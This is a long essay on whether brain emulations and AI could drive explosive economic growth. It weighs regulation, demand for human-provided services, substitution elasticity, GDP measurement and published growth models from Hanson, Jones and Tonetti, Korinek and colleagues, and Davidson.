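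AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives more examples of this kind. Between 1978 and 2013, American utilities started no reactors that they later finished, and countries that kept building reactors still use types designed before 1970. This happened without a world government to enforce it, because most innovation in an industry happens in a few places, and when rules stifle it there, it usually doesn't move elsewhere. The essay adds that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, since others can copy a technology once it exists. Applied to ems, this suggests that rules could delay the first emulation for decades, which fits Hanson's claim that obstacles postpone the start. Rules would be less able to stop ems from spreading after that, because anyone with enough hardware could run a copy, but they could still hold back power stations, which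 can't be built in secret.

### Whether restriction needs the whole world

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that deliberate restrictions on AI are unlikely to hold back growth. They accept that governments could limit the largest training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so strictly that AI became unprofitable. But to hold back growth, these rules would have to last for decades across most of the world, despite enormous incentives to break them. Better software and cheaper chips would also keep reducing the equipment a violator needed, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance.

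Erdil and Besiroglu think AI is more comparable to nuclear weapons than to nuclear energy, because it could bring both wealth and military advantage. Treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though they don't rule it out.

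The argument applies only partly to ems. An em needs no training run that a government could limit, and a stolen copy would be worth as much as the original. But early ems would be easier to police than AI if each one filled ten large servers, as Bara's figure implies. A sizable illegal workforce would then need a large building and enough electricity to be hard to hide.

England's failure is also evidence about a ban on exports, which rival countries had good reason to defeat, whereas most of the delays in the table come from rules that nobody designed to slow the economy. A town can delay a power line by rejecting it, without cooperating with other towns. Erdil and Besiroglu are probably right that governments couldn't keep ems illegal everywhere for decades. But ordinary rules can slow building in many countries without a treaty, particularly if Hanson is right that regulators copy one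 another.

### Emergencies, and ems at the permit office

Rules can change quickly when people are frightened. In early 2020, as Hanson describes, health authorities planned to treat Covid-19 like earlier viruses, then almost all of them switched to lockdowns and masks at about the same time. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before the West did, but according to AI Impacts their vaccines worked less well, because the best medical research was in the West. Even during the pandemic, most countries refused to allow trials that deliberately infected volunteers. The pandemic suggests that in an emergency regulators can shorten a process of years to months for the products that people most want. But an economy that doubled every month would have grown 512-fold in the nine months that the first vaccines took.

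Ordinary reform takes much longer. Congress negotiated for years before President Trump signed the largest change to American permitting in decades on 3 December 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, the law simplifies environmental approval for energy projects, limits when and how opponents can sue, and makes data centres pay for the new power plants and lines they need. Most Democrats voted against the bill, and many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it. Pressure to build eventually loosens rules, as this law shows, but a few such laws in a generation would not keep up with an economy that doubled every year.

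Ems would also change how agencies work, because applying for a permit and judging the application are both mostly cognitive work. An em could draft an impact statement overnight, and an em official could read it the next morning, along with every public comment. The FDA's 16 months could shrink to days. Some steps would still take a fixed time, such as a wildlife survey that has to cover a breeding season, or the period the law gives residents to object. Em lawyers would also help opponents, by making it as cheap to challenge a project as to propose one. If courts allowed it, each new power line could face thousands of well-argued lawsuits.

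Elias Hakansson, an Econlib reader who defended the monthly doubling, pointed out that politics among ems would also run a thousand times faster. That would help in a city governed by ems, where a planning dispute lasting two subjective years could be over in less than a day. But at the start the voters, judges and landowners would all be human. If they insisted on deciding for themselves whether a power line could cross their county, approval would be human-only work, and ems could speed it up only by offering better terms.

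## Services that people want from other people

Landowners who insist on a human judge, however good an em judge might be, care about who does the work as well as how well it is done. The same preference affects what people buy. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more to buyers because a human provided them. Better machines can't remove this kind of bottleneck as long as buyers feel that way.

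### Needing a body and wanting a person

Hotel guests want a clean room and rarely care who cleaned it, so an em with a good enough body could take over the cleaning. Therapy works by video and needs no body, but many clients want the therapist to be a person. Looking after small children or frail old people takes a body, and most families also want a human to do it. In sport and live performance, audiences pay to see human effort. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet spectators still follow human tournaments.

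Imas's relational sector can also include jobs in which machines do almost everything. A doctor who handed all the paperwork to machines would still belong to it if patients would pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that nobody has the data to identify these jobs. Someone would have to measure how much extra buyers would pay to keep a human in each task.

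Official statistics give only a rough idea of the sector's size. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey for May 2023, teaching and library work made up just under 6% of jobs, and healthcare support, which is mostly home carers and nursing assistants, just under 5%. Personal care, including child care, made up 2%, and community and social service, including counsellors and clergy, a little under 2%. Together these groups held about 14% of jobs and earned about 11% of wages. Including registered nurses raises these shares to 16% of jobs and 14% of wages. Since wages are about two thirds of national income, the groups' wages equal 7% to 9% of GDP. Some of these workers do tasks that don't need a human, and the count leaves out musicians, athletes and waiters, so a fair range is 5% to 10% of GDP.

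### Hanson's version with human-only jobs

Hanson worked out what happens if people go on wanting some services only from humans, perhaps because there is status in being served by a real person. In the basic model, ems take over the whole of labour's exponent, 0.25. In this version humans keep 0.05 of it, and the other 0.20 joins the 0.02 for ordinary computers:

g = 1% + 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.5 × g + 0.22 × (g + 34.7%)

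This leaves 0.28 × g = 8.7%, so g is 31% and output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. Growth stays just above the 30% that economists call explosive. The table shows the results for other shares.

| Human-only share of output | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18 months |
| 2% | 39% | 21 months |
| 5% | 31% | 27 months |
| 10% | 21% | 39 months |
| 15% | 14% | 4.9 years |

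In the long run, human wages grow almost as fast as output. But their share of output drops from 25% to 5%, so the average wage doesn't return to its old level until output per person has risen fivefold, which takes about five and a half years at this growth rate.

Human-only work has a larger effect on the forecast of monthly doubling, which requires land and other fixed inputs to make up no more than 2% of production. If human-only work makes up another 5%, the doubling time rises from one month to 3.6 months.

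Even so, this result is mild because it assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Human-only services stay at 5% of spending, however abundant everything else becomes, only if σ has that value. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a model of AI and an ageing workforce, labour's total share of income likewise stays fixed as AI expands only if σ is exactly 1. The next table starts from a 5% share and keeps the amount of human service fixed while the output of everything else grows.

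| Growth in everything else | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 34% | 12% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 100-fold | 84% | 27% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000-fold | 98% | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |

If σ is 0.5 and the rest of the economy grows at 45% a year, total growth falls to about 7% by the time the rest of the economy is a hundred times its original size. Total growth therefore depends on how strongly people still prefer human providers as the alternatives become nearly free.

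### Whether buyers pay more for a human

A recent experiment found no preference for games designed by people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Another AI designed games on its own, from a single prompt and without being able to play them. Buyers then stated how much of their own bonus money they would give up to play each game instead of a plain version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

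The AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers didn't know who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The change in that lead could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human-designed games either. Buyers who didn't know the designers couldn't tell which games were which, and gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-made and the human ones 58%.

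But a one-minute game made by a stranger is very different from child care, since the buyer never meets the designer. An AI also wrote the code for the "human" games. Conlon and Schwardmann say that their results may not extend to markets with stars, such as music and books, and that buyers who knew the maker might behave differently.

Imas describes an experiment with art prints that points the other way. People offered real money for a print made by either an artist or an AI. When there was only one copy, they offered much more for the artist's print. When they heard there would be 500 copies, their offers for the artist's print fell a lot, while their offers for the AI's print didn't change. Imas argues that buyers of the single print were paying for a connection with one particular person, and that this connection is weaker when there are 500 copies.

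Companies also offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), the opening of an essay by Imas, describes how Starbucks spent years automating its cafés, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay, but ceramic cups and better seats don't need a barista. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) reports that IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants after a chatbot took over about 47% of customer inquiries, and that the new service brought in roughly €1.3 billion. Customers bought advice from people, but the example doesn't show whether they would have paid more for it than for equally good advice from a machine.

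### How far the preference survives better machines

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which occupations they would support automating. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each person rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, first for AI as it was in 2025 and then for AI that did the job better than a human and for less money. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Much of the resistance was therefore about quality and cost, and would fade as AI became better and less expensive.

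According to the study's abstract, reposted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), people find it morally wrong to automate 12% of occupations, whatever the machine can do. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how repugnant people found automating each occupation, clergy (5.91), child care workers (5.86) and marriage and family therapists (5.64) scored highest, followed by administrative judges and athletes, while file clerks scored 2.17.

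People gave up nothing by holding these opinions, so a parent who calls machine child care wrong might still use it if a human carer cost a hundred times as much. But widely shared disgust can lead to laws that bind even buyers who would happily have used the machine. The 12% is also a share of occupations, so it is a poor guide to spending.

The evidence suggests that people care little about who made a product and more about who is on the other side of a relationship. None of it measures σ at the prices that matter for Hanson's forecast, because the games cost under a dollar and survey respondents paid nothing. We still don't know how many hours of human care a family would buy when the machine version is nearly free.

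### Whether an em would count

All the evidence so far concerns AI. Nobody seems to have tested how buyers would respond to an emulation of a person they know or know of, so what follows is conjecture.

Wong's argument for a lasting human role clearly doesn't apply to ems. Wong argues that AI learns from records, while some skills come only from living through things, such as sensing that a pupil has stopped following or sitting with many patients through bad news. In Wong's model, tasks that require such skills stay human however cheap computing becomes. Existing measures of which jobs AI threatens largely don't capture this. Across 746 American occupations, the most commonly used measure rises with the amount of personal contact in a job, but the correlation drops from 0.40 to 0.06 after adjusting for how intellectually demanding the job is, so nurses and office clerks can look equally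 exposed. An em of a veteran nurse, however, would remember sitting with those patients. Ems could therefore do the tasks that Wong reserves for humans, and only buyers' feelings would prevent it.

Those feelings might favour ems in some cases. A client who has trusted the same therapist for ten years might accept that therapist's em, which remembers all the sessions, long before accepting an unfamiliar AI. The game experiment did not test familiarity with a particular provider. But if 500 copies of an art print weaken the sense of connection with its maker, a thousand copies of a therapist might weaken a client's sense of connection too, and the client would have trouble checking a promise that there was only one.

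Sport would probably stay human, since an em's body is a machine. Religious organizations would have to decide whether an em can hold office, and they could well disagree. Any guess here is very uncertain, but therapy, tutoring and advice look easier for ems to enter than infant care or live music.

Ems would also be customers, with the same need for company as the people they were copied from. But they could get it from other ems, whose number can grow as fast as the economy, so demand for services that only biological humans can provide would come almost entirely from biological humans.

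### How GDP weights what people buy

If the preference for human providers turns out to be strong and human-only services come to dominate spending, measured growth could be slow while factories keep multiplying, as Binder allows, because of how statisticians calculate real GDP.

Real GDP growth is an average across goods, weighted by each good's current share of spending, so a good that becomes very cheap usually counts for little. Statisticians update the weights regularly and link the results, a method called chain-weighting. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle gives the example of light. Buying an hour of good reading light took three hours of work in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP, although little else would function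 without it. Coyle expects AI to follow the same pattern, with more of the economy's value moving to human relationships.

In the next table, factory output doubles every year, a continuously compounded growth rate of 69%. Human-only service stays fixed in quantity and starts at 5% of spending, and σ is 0.5.

| Year | Factory output (start = 1) | Human-only share of spending | GDP growth | GDP (start = 1) |
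|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 66% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 17% | 57% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 46% | 38% | 9.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 77% | 16% | 15 |
| 8 | 256 | 93% | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% | 1% | 20 |

By the tenth year GDP has almost stopped growing, just under the ceiling that weak links set, while factories produce a thousand times as much as at the start. Measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. Output has risen about 970-fold at first-year prices, but only 2% at tenth-year prices, when machine-made goods are worth almost nothing compared with an hour of a nurse's time. Chain-weighting gives a 20-fold rise. All three measures are valid, but the second column is more useful for judging how many power stations or weapons there could be.

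Paying a singer also takes no steel or electricity away from factories. How quickly the number of factories grows depends on how much of their output goes into building more of them. In Binder's calculations, human consumption slowed this growth but did not stop it.

A strong preference for human services could still slow the building of factories indirectly, though, by making them less worthwhile to build. Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, raised this effect in the same interview with Patel. If people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, the price of a robot falls quickly. If one robot can become 100 in a year, but the price of a robot falls to a hundredth of what it was, an owner who wants ballet tickets gains nothing by waiting for the robots to multiply. Imas similarly argued that owners who have had enough of what capital produces would get lower returns,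 and would spend more and invest less.

### New goods and slow growth under full automation

Trammell separately argues, using an example with two goods, that measured growth could be slow even if machines did everything and nobody preferred human providers.

At first people can make only the first good, and output and GDP both grow by 2% a year. Each time the quantity of the first good doubles, an extra unit of it is worth half as much. Then an advance automates all production and also makes a second good possible. An extra unit of the second good is worth the same however much people have. The advance arrives just when people have enough of the first good that an extra unit of it is worth the same as an extra unit of the second.

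For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People put all the extra capacity into the second good, and GDP also grows by 30% a year. By the end they spend 1/67 of their money on the first good and the rest on the second.

After that, productivity in the first good grows by 100% a year, while productivity in the second stops improving. Each doubling of the first good halves its marginal value, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by about 1.5% a year (100% ÷ 67), which is slower than before automation.

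Without the second good, GDP would have grown by 2%, then 30%, then 100% a year. The second good makes people much better off, but it cuts measured growth by a factor of 67. If people could get only a limited amount of value from the first good, however much of it they had, growth would fall to zero.

One critic replied that this is ordinary cost disease, because if people could always have made a little of the second good, the slowdown would eventually come with or without automation, as they grew rich enough to want it. Trammell accepts that the mechanism is close to Baumol's but thinks the timing would be tied to automation, because the inventions that automate everything would probably also create goods that nobody could have made before.

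The argument shows that slow measured growth is possible under full automation, and Trammell doesn't claim more than that. New goods might equally improve faster than average and raise growth. Trammell thinks it more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above the roughly 10% a year that the fastest-growing East Asian economies have sustained. The same reasoning applies to ems, whose engineers would also invent new goods, and is a reason not to treat GDP as a direct measure of what an em economy can do.

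### What the owners of capital want

New goods also make it less likely that human services will take over spending. Trammell imagines a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that automation would soon give people all the yogurt, yurts and horses they could use, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead spent it on things that didn't exist yet, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Human-only services can dominate spending only if people come to prefer them to everything else money can buy, including goods that ems have yet to invent.

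In an economy where ems have driven down wages, the preferences of capital owners matter most. Hanson likewise says that future human wages depend on whether those owners place a strong special value on human services. Trammell adds that the owners who matter in the long run are those who never stop wanting more capital, because they save the most.

The share of income spent on human services can fall quickly if the people who buy them save less than the people who don't. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, capital earns 50% a year, and both groups reinvest whatever they don't spend. The first group spends half its income, all on human services, and the second spends a tenth of its income, all on other things. After ten years the second group owns 88% of the capital, and spending on human services has fallen from 25% of capital income to 6%. After twenty years it is below 1%.

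Imas doubts that many people want capital for its own sake. Most rich people want the admiration of others, and the great industrial fortunes paid for libraries or passed to heirs who spent them. Patel answers that those fortunes broke up because their owners died. His answer is stronger in a world of ems, because an em copied from a rich founder need not die and, if the law let it own shares, could keep reinvesting indefinitely.

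Measured growth would also depend on whether statisticians counted ems as equipment or as people. GDP includes what people consume and what firms invest in, but leaves out what firms use up in production. The electricity that runs ems would therefore be left out as a business expense if they counted as equipment, but would add to GDP as household consumption if they counted as people. There could soon be far more ems than humans, and they would spend almost nothing on human nurses or singers, so counting them as people would bring measured growth much closer to the growth of the factories.

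## Growth paths when the constraints are combined

Counting ems as people would change measured growth, but how fast the factories multiply depends on how soon machines take over the work that still needs humans. Scarce builders, slow experiments and a preference for human service all delay that, and one delay can prolong another. For example, a shortage of electricians can delay the laboratory that might develop a robot electrician. Some economists have modeled several of these delays together, and others have based forecasts on their judgment of which matter most.

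### A loop of output, ideas and machines

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy with σ at 0.3, in which every task on a fixed list is essential and either people or machines can do it. Four things happen continuously:

1. Firms hand a task to machines as soon as the machines do it more cheaply, either because the machines have improved or because wages have risen.
2. The economy divides its output. A fifth goes into new machines and buildings, a constant share pays for research, and people consume the rest.
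3. Research adds to the stock of ideas. A 1% larger stock makes machines about 4% more productive but people only 0.5% more productive. Ideas also get harder to find. When the stock doubles, the same research makes it grow only an eighth as fast.
4. Better machines raise output, which pays for more research and pushes up wages, so firms automate more tasks.

Machines do some tasks much better than others. Jones and Tonetti fit this ranking of tasks to their history of American automation and hold it fixed. Coey objects that the ranking would change, because shortages would draw research towards the tasks causing them.

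The model assumes that research uses the same mix of inputs as everything else the economy makes. It does not separately account for slow cell cultures, year-long trials or permits, so the simulation probably overestimates progress in medicine and underestimates it in mathematics.

### Past trends, or everything like computers

In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.

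At the faster speed, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in computer manufacturing, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Modeled income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, so the model must stop applying at some point before then.

These figures come from Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, which has a warning on its title page that the numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti's January draft had income in 2060 at 19% above trend instead of 13%. Slides that Jones presented in May show growth in the faster case reaching 13% in 2040 instead of nearly 10%.

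The date of 2060 makes more sense as a length of time than as a forecast, about 40 years from the moment when machines of every kind start to improve like computers. The simulation begins in 2020, and the American economy has not been growing at 4.2% since then.

Growth explodes if a 1% rise in output eventually leads, through extra research and automation, to a further rise of more than 1%. At the slower speed the further rise is 0.95%, so each round adds less than the one before and growth settles at a steady rate. At the faster speed it is 2.06%, so each round adds more and growth accelerates without end.

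At the slower speed, the steady growth rate is 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get near it. The rate is the return multiplied by the growth of the human workforce and divided by one minus the return, or 0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05, so it is sensitive to both inputs. If the workforce grew by 0.33% a year, as Korinek and colleagues assume for the United States, the rate would be about 6%. If workforce growth stayed at 1% but the return were 0.90, it would be 9%.

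Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for estimating the return from data:

return ≈ (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

Here 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks each year, and 3% is the annual growth of total output. With an automation rate of 1.7% a year and σ at 0.3, the return is about 1. If ChatGPT's estimates made past automation look twice as fast as it was, the return falls to 0.57 and growth eventually settles at 1.3%. If σ is 0.5, the return is 1.3 and growth explodes, though a rule of thumb in the paper puts the explosion about 170 years away. For the faster speed, the same rule gives 23 years, while the full simulation takes nearly 40.

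Small changes in the inputs therefore determine whether growth ever explodes, much as they did in Hanson's version with improving technology. They matter far less over the next few decades, when growth at the slower speed stays close to 2% in every case.

### If 3% of tasks always need a person

Jones and Tonetti run each speed once for each of their three long-run cases. In the case where some tasks stay human forever, they set the share of those tasks at 3%. Growth then rises for a time before falling to the rate at which people improve.

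At the slower speed, that 3% makes no visible difference for 75 years, which can be explained by the weak-link formula. At today's cost shares, the people doing 3% of tasks earn about 9% of the income of American private business. If machines did all the other tasks in unlimited amounts and nobody changed jobs, output would reach 2.8 times its present level. If everyone moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well, it would reach about 18 times its present level. An economy growing at 2% a year would take more than 140 years to grow that much.

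At the faster speed, income is about 13 times its 2020 level by 2050, so the limit would matter around the middle of the century. A small set of human-only tasks is therefore decisive under the fast growth that Hanson forecasts, though it is almost irrelevant when growth is slow.

### How a model reaches 15% growth by 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues in September 2026. The scenarios run only to 2030 and assume that AI affects only cognitive work. In them, American output would grow by 2% a year without AI.

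| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work is done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI, 2030 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
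| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The extreme scenario reaches 15.4% even though robots take over no physical work and σ is 0.5. The main reason is that a large one-off gain arrives very quickly. AI does about 1.4% of people's tasks in mid-2026 and 30% at the start of 2030, and most of the increase comes after 2027.

Capital contributes even more to the extra output than productivity does. By 2030 the economy has 56% more machines, buildings and computers than it would have had without AI. When each input is weighted by its share of income, the extra capital accounts for roughly three quarters of the extra output and higher productivity for a little under half, while unemployment subtracts about a sixth.

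The scenario's weakness as a test of physical bottlenecks is that the model has no builders, permits or electrical transformers that could run short. Instead, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. Korinek and colleagues chose this generous figure because much of the new capital would be computing hardware, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two. According to The State of AI, a newsletter, halving the figure cuts the extreme scenario's gain in GDP from 32% to 21% and leaves the average wage 9% lower than without AI, instead of 10% higher.

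Growth of 15% would also be hard to sustain. If the scenario's adoption curves continued past 2030, AI would do about half of people's tasks by 2032 and 60% by 2034. Cognitive work is only 62% of the total, so by then almost none of it would be left to automate, and growth would fall back unless robots had begun to do the other tasks.

Research adds very little, because physical tasks hold it back and new ideas take decades to accumulate. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound because their model leaves out the possibility that new ideas lead to more automation, which drives the whole of Jones and Tonetti's simulation.

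Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for the public, adds that the extreme scenario would probably need AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it quickly. Some economists who reviewed the work thought it was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Four or five per cent, or thirty

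In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They do not doubt AI's abilities, and they accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour.

Some advise thinking about levels before growth rates. Expecting a country to be twice as rich in 15 years means predicting growth of 4.7% a year, and expecting it to be ten times as rich means predicting 16.6%. Growth of 30% a year for 15 years would make it 51 times as rich. This arithmetic is a useful check on casually quoted numbers, but it can't show that a level is impossible.

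Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs five things to be true together:

- Machines take over work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not on messy jobs, human services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest enough to make it.
- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- Technology advances explosively because AI does the research.

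Not all five are necessary. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario passes 15% with almost no contribution from research, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion* an automated economy doubles in about a year with no new technology. Automation across the whole economy and continued spending on its products matter much more, and these are where cost disease and weak links limit growth.

Some of these conclusions would be different for ems than for AI. Moll and Imas say that AI differs from adding a million workers to the economy, but an em is a worker and could take a whole job on its first day. Ems would also buy computers and electricity, so firms would find customers more easily. Attacks could be worse, since a thief can copy an em and a saboteur can erase one. Jones points out that weak links make such harm come faster than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link. Messy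 physical jobs and human services would limit growth as much as they do with AI.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Moll and Imas call even 10% extremely unlikely over a period that includes 2040.

McCluskey attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when capable robots will arrive. McCluskey forecasts around 2030, while Jones's slower calibration puts it in the 2040s or later. McCluskey argues that AI has already learned to transfer skills between tasks and that this will extend to physical tasks. In McCluskey's view, robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering. Some tasks, such as caring for people with dementia, might stay human, but McCluskey doesn't think industry needs them to expand.

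If McCluskey is right about robots, 30% by 2040 is not an unreasonable forecast. That would leave about ten years to build up production, and estimates of how fast automated industry could copy itself run well above 30%. The two forecasts therefore differ more in their assumptions about robots than in their theories of growth, with human services as a second source of doubt. Robot makers had sent only a few thousand humanoids to factories and warehouses by mid-2026, so 2030 looks early for capable robots. But Moll and Imas can call 30% by 2040 "extremely unlikely" only if they are confident that capable robots won't arrive in the early 2030s either, and the growth models give no grounds for that confidence.

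### The earlier case for explosive growth

It was already unclear whether bottlenecks would stop explosive growth when Tom Davidson reviewed the subject for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) put the chance of explosive growth, meaning world growth above 30% a year, before 2100 at more than 10%. This estimate combined a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that such AI leads to explosive growth.

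According to this argument, growth kept speeding up for thousands of years because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880, families in the richest countries started having fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people and growth stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore the feedback loop because an economy can use its output to build more of them.

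Davidson notes that emulations could do the same, and lists Hanson's 2001 paper among the four works on AI and growth that he studied most closely for the review. The argument applies even better to ems than to AI, because a copied em is another person who can have ideas.

Davidson recognised that a few tasks might hold everything else back, such as care that people want from a human. Building, moving materials and running experiments could also be too slow. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, partly because only one country would need to remove the obstacles, but admitted spending very little time on the question. The weak-link models of 2026 are mostly attempts to analyse it more thoroughly.

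Economists who forecast long-run growth were much more doubtful. In the most recent survey that Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the survey included no information about advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

In a 2023 review for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded, much as Davidson did, that explosive growth was plausible once AI could do most human work, but that high confidence was not justified. They also pointed out that a one-off rise in output means very fast growth if it happens within a few years, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

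### What ems would do first

Ems would take over cognitive work much more completely than AI does in that scenario, but the gain would still take years. Suppose an em at first cost as much as the person it replaced, and its price then halved every two years, as in Hanson's basic model. Suppose also that cognitive work made up a third of GDP and σ were 0.5. If nobody changed jobs, output would be 20% higher after two years, 33% higher after four and 48% higher after ten. Annual growth would start at nearly 10% and fade to almost nothing.

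The gain is much larger if office workers move to physical jobs and the economy builds more capital. The table shows how far output could rise if cognitive work became practically free, assuming that cognitive work, physical work and capital each receive a third of GDP.

| Response to free cognitive work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes jobs, no extra capital | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
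| All cognitive workers move to physical jobs | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| They move, and capital grows as fast as output | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |

The middle row is lower than the earlier estimates for moving office workers because it includes no extra tools for the new builders. The bottom row is sensitive to the starting shares. Korinek and colleagues count more work as cognitive, and with their starting shares the rise at a σ of 0.5 would be sevenfold instead of fourfold.

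Building the extra capital takes time. Suppose σ is 0.5 and every cognitive worker has already moved. If the economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, capital takes about 23 years to grow fourfold. If it invests 40%, the same growth takes about eight years. A fourfold rise in output over ten years would mean average growth of 15% a year, as in the extreme scenario for 2030. Growth could exceed 30% only if the rise took about five years or less, and retraining millions of people that fast would be very hard.

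Much of this gain may have occurred before the first em exists. If ems arrive decades from now in an economy where AI already does most cognitive work, they would add only the judgement that AI still lacks and the motor skills that a human brain brings to a robot body.

### The slow middle and the last tasks

Once cognitive work is cheap, further growth has to come from machines taking over physical work. The growth rates in the table equal the fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year, divided by 1 − σ.

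| Human share of tasks halves every | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (US private business since 1950) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 6% |
| 17 years (computer manufacturing) | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 10 years | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 5 years | 20% | 28% | 46% |

If automation continued at the speed of the past 70 years, growth after the em boom would be much like today's, perhaps a little faster. For growth to reach 30% a year, the human share of tasks would have to halve about every five years if σ is 0.5, and about every three years if it is 0.3. σ therefore sets both the size of the first gain and how much growth the economy gets from each task that machines take over.

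A larger economy would also do more research. If ems raised output by a factor of 2.7, the figure for a σ of 0.3, and the share of output spent on research stayed the same, ideas would at first arrive 2.7 times as fast in Jones and Tonetti's model. The effect weakens as ideas get harder to find. After 25 years, machines would be about 2.4 times as productive as they would otherwise have been, and eventually nearly 4 times. Together with higher wages, this would eventually cut the human share of tasks by more than 40%. The extra automation would roughly match what the United States achieved in 35 to 40 years, but it would take decades, so it wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own.

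The model probably understates what ems could do here, because an em economy could put most of its engineers on robot bodies, which it would need in large numbers. About 53 million jobs in the United States are in manual groups, including cooks, cleaners and farm workers. If one body did the work of four people, about 13 million bodies could fill them. Makers are on course to ship around 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If they made that many bodies good enough for an em in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have built 13 million in about eight years.

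The growth path therefore depends on whether good, cheap bodies for ems arrive before or after the ems themselves. If they were already available when ems arrived, the slow middle period would be very short, and the economy could move almost directly to building factories that build factories. If they came 30 years later, growth would be fast for a decade or two and then ordinary for a long period, during which plumbers and builders would be very well paid.

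Once machines took over the last physical tasks, growth would accelerate to about one doubling a year, at the rates estimated for automated American industry. A few services that only humans could provide would be enough to end the acceleration in GDP. If those services made up 3% of today's tasks and σ were 0.3, output could reach at most 18 times its present level. Ems and the capital investment they induced would already have raised output 2.7-fold, leaving room for fewer than three more doublings.
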